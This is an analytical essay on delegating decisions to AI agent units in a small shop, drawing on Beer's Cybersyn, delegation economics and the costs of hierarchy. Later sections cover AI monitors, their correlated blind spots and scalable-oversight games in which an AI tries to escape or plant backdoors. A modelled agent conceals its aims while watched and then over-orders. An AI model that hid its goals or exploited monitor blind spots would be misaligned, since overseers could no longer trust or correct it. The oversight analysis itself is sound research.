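Beer believed that the right amount of freedom could be calculated. In his 1973 lecture *Fanfare for Effective Freedom*, he argued that liberty is "a computable function of effectiveness" in any system "whose objectives are known". He thought people who treat freedom and oppression only as values end up fighting for their own interests. In 1979 he repeated the claim but made freedom depend on "systemic purpose as perceived".

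The condition about objectives matters most. Suppose each group loses €2,000 a year by stocking parts for frames made before 1990, and these parts keep 300 old bicycles in use. If the owner's objective is profit, she should forbid such parts. If it is to keep old bicycles on the road, €6.67 a bicycle may look cheap, and she can leave the choice to the groups. The facts are the same in both cases, so computing cannot settle the matter until someone has chosen the objective. Beer comes close to admitting this when he changes "known" to "perceived", because two observers may perceive different purposes.

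An owner may also be unable to state her objective fully. An agent told to "keep old bicycles on the road" cannot tell from that whether to sell a cheap brake lever that will last only a year. The owner might know the answer as soon as she saw the case, but she leaves most cases to the agents because she has no time to look at them. Any calculation would therefore use an incomplete objective, which she would have to revise as new cases came to her attention.

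Several critics thought Beer's approach was hostile to freedom, and Thomas (2006) reviews their arguments in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* John Adams, who heard the 1973 lecture, called the model a computerised tyranny. He objected that Beer treated a dispute about objectives as a remote possibility, when Chile's crisis was such a dispute. Peter Checkland feared a system in which supposedly autonomous units have only the freedom that cohesion permits. Werner Ulrich argued that the model shows how a system can keep itself stable but takes its purposes from outside.

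Thomas replies that the critics confuse three questions about freedom, which he takes from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The questions are what obstacles a person meets within a range of choices, how wide the range is, and who sets its boundaries. Suppose the German group may refund up to €50. That limit is the width of its range, and the owner set it, not the group. If the payment system rejects half of the group's refunds, the group also faces an obstacle within that range.

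Thomas's best argument rests on the width of the range. Ulrich complained that the Chilean project merely helped workers become better tools of production. But the governing coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher output could have given these people far more choices, even if they had no part in designing the system.

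Thomas is less convincing about who sets the boundaries. He argues that the model is value-free, so it is not responsible for how governments use it. He then judges Allende's government by Karl Popper's test of whether citizens can remove their rulers without bloodshed, and concludes that it was not hostile to democracy. But voters may be free to replace a president while workers have no say in the limits on their own plant. Popper's test applies only to the rulers, whereas Beer's principle of recursion requires autonomy at every level. Thomas also concedes Adams's main point by calling the model value-free, because the objectives must then come from whoever uses it.

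With AI units, the owner can widen a group's range and still set its boundaries herself. Beer's rule asks nothing more of her.

### The attempt in Chile

The Chilean project, Cybersyn, was an attempt to build this kind of adjustable freedom into the management of nationalised industry. In Beer's 1973 account, each plant had about ten indicators, and its managers were free to add their own. Every day the plant reported its productivity, the ratio of actual to achievable output. A computer program filtered out ordinary fluctuations. If a serious problem remained, the plant had a set time to fix it before the program alerted the level above.

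The historian Eden Medina studied the project through archives and interviews. According to her paper *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), engineers visited plants across the country, drew flow charts of their operations and chose about five critical variables for each, half the number in Beer's account. One variable was absenteeism, which they used as a sign of social unrest.

The filter had to separate real changes from noise. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that it used Bayesian forecasting, a method that revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive. A low figure might be a temporary oddity, a sudden drop to a new level, or the start of a steady or accelerating decline. If the French group delivered 90 per cent of its orders on time for weeks and then 60 per cent on one Monday, the program would have to calculate whether 90 or 60 was more likely on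 Tuesday.

A warning went first to the enterprise's government-appointed manager. If he did not correct the fault within the time allowed, the warning went to the committee for his sector. Beer called choosing this recovery time "designing freedom", and thought the right period would give each enterprise the most autonomy compatible with the viability of the whole.

Suppose the shop's groups have 40 serious faults in a month. They can fix 32 of these themselves, and each day they fix half of the fixable ones still open. The other eight need the owner. If she hears of every fault at once, she gets 40 cases. If she hears only of faults still open after a recovery time of three days, she gets 12, because the groups have fixed all but four of the 32. But the eight that need her run for three days longer.

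The delay helps because the faults that last are mostly the ones the groups cannot fix. If every open fault had the same chance of repair each day, however old it was, a fault worth leaving to the group on Monday would still be worth leaving to it on Thursday, and there would be no reason to set a deadline. Someone choosing a recovery time therefore needs to know how quickly a unit's chance of fixing a fault falls and how much harm the fault does each day. Three days may be acceptable for a wrong price on one brake lever but is too long for a leaked customer list.

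In Chile, the project team set the recovery times, so the enterprises did not choose the limits of their own autonomy, even in the design.

Much of the system remained unfinished when the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. Medina describes four components.

| Component | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | A telex network linking enterprises to Santiago | The only part the government used regularly |
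| Cyberstride | Programs to filter the daily figures and issue warnings | Produced its first printout in March 1972 |
| CHECO | A simulation of the Chilean economy | Never passed the experimental stage |
| Opsroom | A room where officials could view the data and decide | Had a prototype by late December 1972 but never became operational |

By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, and these brought in half of the sector's revenue. Enterprises could send figures only once a day, and the project could use only one mainframe computer. But the government received daily reports based on figures a few days old, whereas economic statistics had previously taken about six months.

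The network proved most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government received about 2,000 messages a day about which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were needed. A senior official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. This is good evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about autonomy, because the government was using the network to direct scarce resources from the centre.

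The evidence about autonomy is less favourable. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the enterprises' figures through the computer every afternoon and sent the results to the state development agency, CORFO, without notifying the enterprises' managers. If that was the normal practice, the recovery time had no effect, because the higher level learned of a fault before the manager had a chance to fix it. Benadof was recalling events from some thirty years earlier, but he was in a good position to know.

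The project did not give workers much control either. Engineers had instructions to build their models of the factories together with workers' committees, but many dealt only with management or condescended to the workers, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He thought people accepted the work as long as it made traditional management more effective.

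At MADEMSA, an electrical appliance maker, the manager reported that the indicators motivated employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses. But he was also director of the state computer agency, and the factory dropped the project when he left. Medina concludes that the new technology tended to entrench management practices that had already disempowered workers. Parts of the project did help the government manage daily operations and survive the strike, so she does not regard it as a complete failure.

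Chile therefore did not test Beer's rule properly, but it does show how easily a supervisor can skip the safeguard on which the rule depends. A supervisor with the data she needs to wait three days can also use it to intervene on the first afternoon. Beer warned in 1973 that the tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people used them without the rest of the design. The shop's owner could set the software to hold back minor alerts for three days, but she could switch that delay off after one bad week.

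### Delegating to someone who wants something slightly different

Economists have studied a narrower question that can be answered exactly. A principal, who has the authority to make a decision, must choose whether to delegate it to an agent, a person or program that knows more but wants something slightly different. The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes this model and then extends it.

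Suppose the German group orders brake pads every week. The right order for the shop is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000 pads, and only the group knows it. Measured in thousands, the right order t is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The group always wants to order more than the owner would, by a fixed amount b, perhaps because it cares about sales and not about the cost of storage. An order of d gives the owner a loss of (d − t)². An error of 200 pads gives a loss of 0.04 and an error of 400 gives 0.16, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

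If the owner decides without any information, her best choice is the average, 0.5. Her expected loss is then

∫₀¹ (0.5 − t)² dt = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If she delegates without restrictions, the group always orders t + b. The order is wrong by exactly b every week, so her loss is b². Delegating is better when b² is less than 1/12, her expected loss if she decides without knowing t. That means b must be less than 1/√12, or about 0.289, so she should leave the decision to the group unless it over-orders by more than 289 pads. With b = 0.2, her loss from delegating is 0.040, less than half her expected loss from deciding herself.

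The break-even point rises with the owner's uncertainty. If the right order could be anywhere from 0 to 2,000 pads, a blind decision would cost four times as much, and she could tolerate an excess of 577 pads. This supports giving units more discretion in turbulent times, as long as their preferences do not also move further from hers. But Anesi and Seidmann give an example, with three unequally likely states, in which greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable.

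The owner might instead ask the group what it sees and then decide herself, but the group has a reason to exaggerate, and she knows it. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that delegating is better than asking unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In the example with b = 0.2, the group can credibly report only whether the right order is below or above 100 pads. The owner would respond by ordering 50 or 550, the averages of the two ranges. When the right order is exactly 100, the group wants 300, which is equally far from 50 and 550. It prefers 50 when the right order is lower than 100 and 550 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But the report is so vague that the owner's expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, which is lower than if she decided without a report but higher than if she delegated.

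Delegation does not have this advantage in every kind of decision. In the model in *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed principal can only approve or reject a project, and an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as delegating the decision. So if the owner only has to say yes or no to a new supplier, asking for a recommendation may be as good as delegating.

### What a cap is worth

The owner need not choose between full discretion and none. She could forbid orders above some cap c. The group would then order t + b as long as that is below the cap, and c in every other week. It reaches the cap when t = c − b, so for any cap between b and 1 her expected loss is

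L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − t)² dt, with t running from c − b to 1

which works out as b²c − ⅔b³ + ⅓(1 − c)³. Its slope is b² − (1 − c)², and this is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap for b = 0.2 is therefore 0.8, or 800 pads.

In the 60 per cent of weeks when the right order is below 600, the group still over-orders by 200, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the loss. In the other weeks, when the right order is between 600 and 1,000, it orders 800, which contributes (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3, or about 0.005. The total is 0.029, compared with 0.040 for unrestricted delegation. The cap of 800 is the order the owner would choose if she knew only that the right order was between 600 and 1,000.

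With the best cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 0.5. The table compares this with the loss under unrestricted delegation. The loss from deciding blind is 0.083 in every row.

| Excess b | Unrestricted delegation | Best cap | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
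| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

A cap matters little when the group's goal is close to the owner's. When b is 0.3 or 0.4, delegating is better than deciding herself only if she sets a cap. The cap raises the break-even value of b from 0.289 to 0.5, where the best cap equals her own blind guess and delegation gains her nothing.

A cap differs from a veto, which lets the owner reject an order after seeing it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto shapes its proposals to get past it, so they reveal less about what it knows. The finding concerns the average loss over ordinary decisions, so it gives the owner no reason to give up her power to stop a rare and disastrous one.

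Sometimes she should also forbid choices in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann found this in cases with a limited number of possible states. Their example is a jury that is unsure about murder and would like to compromise by convicting on a lesser charge that nobody thinks the defendant committed. In the shop, suppose the right order is always 0, 500 or 1,000 pads, and the group still wants 200 too many. If the owner permits only those three orders, the group chooses correctly every time. When the right order is 0, for example, the group wants 200, which is closer to 0 than to 500, so it orders 0. If she also permitted 200, the group would order 200.

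Their most surprising result is that a less expert agent can serve the principal better. Suppose the group can tell only whether the right order is below or above 500, and the owner permits orders of 250 or 750. If the right order is below 500, the group wants 450 on average, which is closer to 250. If it is above 500, the group wants 950 on average, which is closer to 750. The group therefore makes the choice she would make, and her loss is 0.5²/12, or 0.021. This is less than the 0.029 she loses with a fully informed group and the best cap. A fully informed group with the same two options would choose 750 whenever the right order was above 300, and her loss would rise to 0.041.

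An owner may therefore gain by giving an AI unit a coarse forecast instead of all the sales data. This works only if the unit can't get the details elsewhere, and a unit that answers customers' messages probably can.

### When the owner does not know what the agent wants

All these figures assume that the owner knows b. Holmström's model treats both parties' preferences as common knowledge, but the owner of an AI unit may not know its preferences, and they may change.

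When the agent is software, an excess the owner knows about may be harmless. If the group over-orders because its forecasts are always 200 pads too high, she can subtract 200 from every order and lose nothing. But if it is trying to get extra stock, it may respond by asking for 400 too many. The model describes this second kind of agent, so before using these figures, the owner would want to find out whether correcting the group's orders makes it ask for more.

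Now suppose b is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability, and she cannot tell which. The average is 0.2, but her expected loss from unrestricted delegation is (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.080, twice the loss when b is certain to be 0.2. The loss depends on the average of b², so uncertainty about b raises it even when the average of b stays the same. The best cap is now 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.72, which reduces the loss to 0.044. A cap of 0.8, which she might choose by treating b as 0.2, would reduce it to 0.045, so a roughly chosen cap does nearly as well as the best one.

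The excess may also change from case to case. Suppose the group orders 200 pads too many in half the weeks and 200 too few in the other half, for reasons unrelated to demand. Its average error is zero, so a monthly total would look perfect, but her loss on each order is still 0.04. To find the errors, she would have to compare individual orders with what the shop needed. A floor of 200 pads and a cap of 800 would again reduce the loss to 0.029.

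The worst case is an agent that conceals what it wants. If the group orders exactly the right amount while the owner is watching, she has good reason to conclude that b is 0 and to remove the cap. If it later orders 600 pads too many each week, her loss is 0.36, more than four times the loss from deciding blind. A cap of 0.8 would have limited her loss to 0.147. However many pads the group wanted, her loss under that cap could not exceed 1/12 + 0.3², or 0.173, which is the loss if the group orders 800 every week.

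If the group really does want what she wants, the same cap would increase her loss by only 0.2³/3, or about 0.003. She gives up little for the protection, and she does not need to learn the group's preferences to set the cap. But an upper limit protects her only from a group that wants too much. A hostile group could order nothing in the weeks when customers need 1,000 pads, so she would need a lower limit as well.

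Caps also require a quantity that the owner can measure and the group cannot split up. A limit of 800 pads per order doesn't work if the group can place two orders or have a subagent place the second, so she has to cap the week's total. No obvious number measures whether advice about an old frame was honest, so she may be unable to cap the agents' most important judgements. If several layers of supervisors each added their own leanings, b would be even harder to estimate.

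### When coordination favours a single decision-maker

Holmström's model has one agent and one decision, whereas the shop's three groups also affect one another. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) show in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that leaving decisions to such groups can be better than centralizing them, even when coordination matters a great deal. The groups' effects on one another are therefore not enough to justify letting the lead agent decide.

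They model a firm with two divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions of one division and cares too much about its profit. Either the managers talk to each other and make their own decisions, or they report to a headquarters that wants the highest total profit and decides for both. The firm can commit itself only to who decides, and cannot promise to use reports in a particular way. *Alonso Dessein Matouschek (2008)* (2010), a wiki page about the article, gives the profit of the first division as

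π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, θ₁ is the decision that would suit the first division's local conditions, and K₁ is a constant. The number δ measures how much it matters that the decisions are close together. The formula for the second division is the same with the roles exchanged.

Suppose the best local price for a brake lever is €10 in France and €20 in Germany, but customers resent a difference between the two. If everyone knows these figures and δ is 1, a headquarters would set prices of €14 and €16, for a total loss of 40. Two groups that each cared only about its own profit would settle on €13.33 and €16.67, for a loss of 44.4, or 11 per cent more. If δ is 10, the losses are 48.8 and 49.9, a difference of about 2 per cent. The difference shrinks because a mismatch now hurts both groups enough that each has its own reason to avoid it.

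The importance of coordination also affects communication. Alonso and colleagues found that managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters' interests are closer to their own. But as coordination becomes more important, managers expect headquarters to impose a compromise, so each exaggerates more to pull it towards their own division. Managers who decide for themselves become more willing to listen to each other, because a failure to coordinate would hurt them both. The advantage of reporting to headquarters therefore shrinks and eventually disappears.

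If the two divisions are alike and the managers' incentives are aligned enough, decentralisation always does better, however much coordination matters. In a summary of the article, Matouschek and colleagues write that if managers are biased enough towards their own divisions and coordination is important enough, an independent headquarters should decide. If one division has much more private information than the others and the bias is small, it can be best to let that division decide for all of them.

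Alfred Sloan's General Motors is one of their examples of coordination without central orders. In 1923 Sloan set up a committee where engineers from the divisions exchanged ideas, while division managers kept control of their own operations. Sloan's account of his own company shows that large firms have used such arrangements, but it does not prove that the committee caused the company's success.

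Unlike Sloan, the shop's owner can write each group's instructions, so she can tell all three to pursue the profit of the whole shop. To the extent that they do, they have less reason to exaggerate and she has less reason to centralise. The lead agent could easily undo this by moving next month's budget to whichever group reports the highest sales, which would give each group a reason to put its own sales first and overstate what its market needs.

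## Whether more layers of AI supervision reduce the discretion left below

A lead agent that moves budgets between groups is itself an AI unit with discretion. Suppose the German group settles 100 refunds a day on its own, and the owner then requires the lead agent to approve each one. The group loses its discretion over refunds, but AI units still settle all 100. A second AI supervisor above the lead agent would not change that number, just as extra layers did not change the owner's share in the example of 1,000 agents. A supervising layer therefore moves discretion from the unit below it to another AI unit, and the owner gains only if that other unit makes better decisions.

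She may have little choice about using AI supervisors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends AI-assisted oversight, among other methods, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It also says that whoever operates the layer that directs the agents should keep oversight coherent when they delegate to subagents.

### The law of requisite hierarchy

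The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin gave a reason for adding layers when he extended Ashby's theory of regulation to social hierarchies in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (published as Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979). *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) states that the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the more uncertain, the more hierarchy an organisation needs for the same result. Aulin added that hierarchy can make up for a lack of ability only "to a certain extent".

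The uncertainty has a precise meaning. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* explains that Aulin added a term to Ashby's law, H(R|D), which measures how uncertain the regulator's response remains once the disturbance is known. With that term, the law becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H is entropy in bits, and E, D, R and K again stand for outcomes, disturbances, responses and buffering. If the regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the law reduces to Ashby's. If it responds at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), so the two terms cancel and its responses remove no variety from the outcomes. A lead agent that uses four responses equally often has 2 bits of variety. If, for each complaint, it chooses at random between two of the four, H(R|D) is 1 bit, and it can remove at most 1 bit from the outcomes.

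The inequality describes a single regulator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains why a weak regulator may need another above it. A control loop reduces variation but usually leaves some, and a second loop can remove part of what is left. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and a second loop with an infrared sensor lowers the setting when the room is empty.

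As a rough illustration, suppose the disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the shop can tolerate 1 bit in the outcomes, so regulation has to remove 5 bits. If every layer removes 1 bit, as the wavering lead agent does, the shop needs five layers. If each agent stops wavering and removes 2 bits, three layers are enough. A single agent with 32 well-chosen responses could remove all 5 bits.

More capable units therefore need fewer layers above them. Principia Cybernetica Web adds that every extra level exposes signals to noise, corruption and delay, so it is best to make one layer as capable as possible. It attributes the trend towards flatter organisations to better education, management and technology. According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, Aulin went much further and argued that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per head rises,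 and that democracy flourishes as the economy grows. The inequality alone cannot support this, because it contains no term for production.

The law also assumes that all the regulators aim for the same outcomes. If the German group is aiming for extra stock, it will get it more reliably as it becomes more capable. As her agents improve, the owner can remove supervisors that only correct mistakes, but she still needs a way to find out what the agents are aiming for.

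### Control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used the loss of intent between layers to explain why firms do not grow without limit. In his model, each level carries out only a fraction α of what the level above intended, so a fraction αⁿ remains after n levels. If α is 0.9, then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the original intent remains after four levels.

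A firm may still gain from another layer. If each supervisor directs ten people, one more layer multiplies the workforce by ten and the useful work by nine. But the firm also has to pay the supervisors, and as the losses accumulate, the next layer eventually costs more than it brings in. AI supervisors may cost much less than human ones, which would let an owner add more layers before reaching that point, but less of her intent would then reach the bottom layer.

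The model assumes that the losses multiply and that no layer restores what another has lost. This fits instructions that each layer rephrases. "Be generous to loyal customers" might become "offer loyal customers discounts" and then "offer discounts". A budget of €5,000 is more likely to pass through four layers unchanged. The owner can also avoid the paraphrasing by giving every agent the same written policy, although each agent must still interpret it.

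Reports also lose content on the way up. If the country groups leave out one serious problem in ten and the lead agent leaves out one in ten of those they report, the owner hears of 81 per cent of the serious problems.

### When a layer corrects errors

To correct an error, a layer needs something to compare the work with. Suppose the lead agent distorts one in ten of the owner's instructions when it rewrites them for the groups. A second agent compares each version with her original and repairs 80 per cent of the distorted ones, so 98 per cent of the instructions are right. After four such steps, 92 per cent are right, compared with 66 per cent without the second agent's checks.

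The second agent may also spoil correct instructions. If it spoils 5 per cent of them, only 93.5 per cent of all instructions are correct after one step, and 76 per cent after four. If it spoils more than about 9 per cent, the owner would do better without it.

A checking layer helps if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of work that arrives wrong, c the share of errors the layer repairs, and f the share of good work it spoils. As the units improve, e falls and the condition becomes harder to meet. If only one instruction in 100 arrives wrong and the layer still repairs 80 per cent of the errors, it must spoil fewer than 0.8 per cent of the good instructions to help. An unchanged supervisor may therefore start to make the work worse as the units below it improve. This is a second reason, besides Aulin's, to remove layers as units become more capable.

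### Redundancy and shared blind spots

Several checkers can also examine the same action in parallel. Beer drew on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a channel needs spare capacity to overcome noise. His example was an emergency plan that starts when someone presses a button. One press carries one bit, and a fault on the line could produce the same signal. If the plan requires ten presses at regular intervals, the signal is one of 1,024 possible patterns, and an accidental start becomes very unlikely. But repetition protects only against random faults. It doesn't help if the person at the button has misunderstood the situation, because the same mistake causes all ten presses.

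The same difference matters for AI checkers. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 per cent of the groups' bad actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of bad actions are invisible to all three, and each monitor still misses 10 per cent in total. Each then misses the invisible 5 per cent and one in nineteen of the rest. The table gives the share of bad actions that all three monitors miss.

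| Monitors | Independent errors | 5% of bad actions invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

If the monitors share a blind spot, the second nearly halves the misses, the third adds almost nothing, and a hundred would still miss 5 per cent. The result is worse if a group tries to avoid being caught, because it may learn which actions the monitors cannot detect and choose only those.

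The low figures also depend on one alarm being enough to stop an action. If each monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of good actions, and these errors are independent too, the three together will stop 5.9 per cent of good actions. If the owner required two alarms out of three, the monitors would wrongly stop about 0.1 per cent of good actions, but they would miss 2.8 per cent of bad ones even with independent errors.

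### How alike the models' errors are

Recent tests suggest that the errors of different AI models are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

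Suppose the shop has two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad actions. If the correlation between their misses is r, both monitors miss a share of 0.01 + 0.09r of bad actions. That share is 7.9 per cent when r is 0.77, and 1.9 to 3.7 per cent when r is between 0.1 and 0.3. These figures are only a guide, because monitors that look for bad actions may be more or less alike than forecasters are.

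An owner who upgrades all her monitors can expect each to miss less, but a larger share of what they still miss may be missed by all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and using a different architecture may not be enough to make the errors differ.

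*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested whether voting helps. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. Still, this suggests that a lone dissenting answer is often worth considering. The owner could have the monitors escalate their disagreements instead of outvoting the minority, but settling them would take time she doesn't have.

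She can also give the monitors different evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends at least three kinds of oversight. One examines single outputs in real time, another reviews the system's performance over many tasks, and the third enforces regulations and contracts. In the shop, one monitor could read messages before the groups send them, an ordinary program could compare promised dates with the couriers' timetables, and a monthly review could look for unusual patterns in refunds. The program would catch a false date even if it seemed plausible to every language model.

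Diversity has a drawback, which Beer illustrated by imagining that Britain had staffed its embassy in Allende's Chile entirely with convinced Marxists. They would have noticed things that ordinary diplomats missed, but London would not have believed them and would probably have relied on the American embassy instead. A lead agent may likewise dismiss the only monitor that detects a problem because its reports do not fit the others' reports.

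Beer's own attempt at redundancy failed for a different reason. Before the 1973 coup, he arranged a coded channel to each of three groups in Chile so that news could reach him past the censors. For their safety, he did not tell any group about the others. One channel failed completely, the second worked for the short time he needed it, and the third lasted longest but eventually became too complicated to use. Having three channels gave him three chances of receiving a message, but he had also counted on them to confirm one another, and he later blamed the secrecy for preventing this. Monitors that cannot communicate are less able to collude, but the owner then needs someone else to compare their reports.

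### Weaker supervisors and stronger units

A different problem arises when the supervisor is less capable than the unit below it. One proposed solution is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to maintain oversight and a Houdini tries to defeat it.

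Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games for every one it loses. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, with the best number of steps in between.

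| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify and vote out a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, in Debate and Wargames, ability helped the Guards and made little difference to the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdinis more, because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked at all. Their working faults were no harder for the Guards to detect.

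The best number of steps depends on a trade-off. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and let A be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. If n steps divide a gap of 400 points equally, the chance that all of them succeed is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ

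| Steps | Success if A = 0 | Success if A = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Every extra step makes oversight worse unless the game favours the Guard. When it does, a second step helps, but a third loses some of the gain. The slopes also differed in the actual games. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increased with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best at larger gaps.

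These success rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. The models they tested covered a range of only 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 depend on the fitted lines staying straight beyond the data. The Houdinis were dishonest because they were prompted to be, and the strongest was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, which today's models far surpass. The trade-off itself is more certain because it follows from the need for every step to succeed.

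A chain may also have to work many times, for example if a laboratory used it for every new model. If each use has a 99% chance of success and each failure is permanent, the chance that the chain has never failed drops below one half after 69 uses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using these protocols in production, although developers do apply other controls to running agents, designed for models that may be hostile.

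### An AI manager in a real shop

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one AI agent managed another in a real business. Claudius, an agent based on Claude, sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. It had lost money in the first phase, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Anthropic therefore added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers.

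The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and granted about eight times as many. Refusing one in nine could be right if most of the requests were reasonable. The refunds are better evidence of a problem, because they suggest that Cash reduced one kind of generosity and allowed another to replace it.

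Cash also failed to catch some of Claudius's mistakes. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots, as one would expect from two copies of the same model.

The business started to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have been in spite of Cash, the chief executive. Anthropic had also given Claudius newer models, better web search and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than Cash, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Anthropic made these changes over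 the same period without a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Still, the required checks gave Claudius new facts, while Cash mostly gave it a second opinion from the same model. For the shop's owner, a timetable that the German group has to consult may help more than a lead agent that approves the group's promises.

### Pathological autopoiesis

An oversight layer may also continue after it has stopped being useful. Beer took the term autopoiesis from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. It describes a system that keeps producing itself, as a body does while its cells die and are replaced. Beer wrote in *Brain of the Firm* that an enterprise is "in the business of preserving its own organization" (quoted in Asymmetric Leadership's *Limitations with Viable Systems Modeling*, 2023). Oxford University, for example, remains recognisably itself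 while its staff and departments change.

Beer considered autopoiesis, or self-production, normal for a viable system and for its operational units, which he called its "autopoietic generators" in *Viable System Model*. The metasystem exists to serve those units, and Beer called it pathological autopoiesis when part of the metasystem comes to serve its own survival instead. An example is an audit department that invents new forms so that it will need more auditors.

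An AI monitor could end up in this condition even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose the shop's monitor reports 50 suspicious messages a day, and 45 of them contain false promises. The groups then improve until only five messages a day contain false promises. If the owner judges the monitor by how many messages it reports, and adjusts its instructions whenever the number falls, the monitor may still report 50 a day, of which 45 are now false alarms. The groups may start to write messages that get past the monitor but are less clear to customers. If the lead agent then adds a second monitor to sort out the false alarms, the shop has another layer that it needs only because of the first.

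Project Vend is a milder example of supervision that helps nobody. Claudius and Cash sometimes messaged all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Nothing suggests that either agent was protecting its position, and Anthropic largely stopped this with firmer prompts.

Cardoso-Castro and Espinosa (2019), in *Identification Of Organisational Pathologies*, observed that finding such disorders still depended mostly on an experienced consultant's judgement. They proposed combining Beer's model with social network analysis, which maps who communicates with whom. One of their measures, betweenness, is how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Agents leave complete message logs, so the owner could calculate this every week. If the monitor's betweenness rose while the number of real faults fell, she would have a reason to investigate. This would not prove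 that something was wrong, because a lead agent that coordinates well also has high betweenness.

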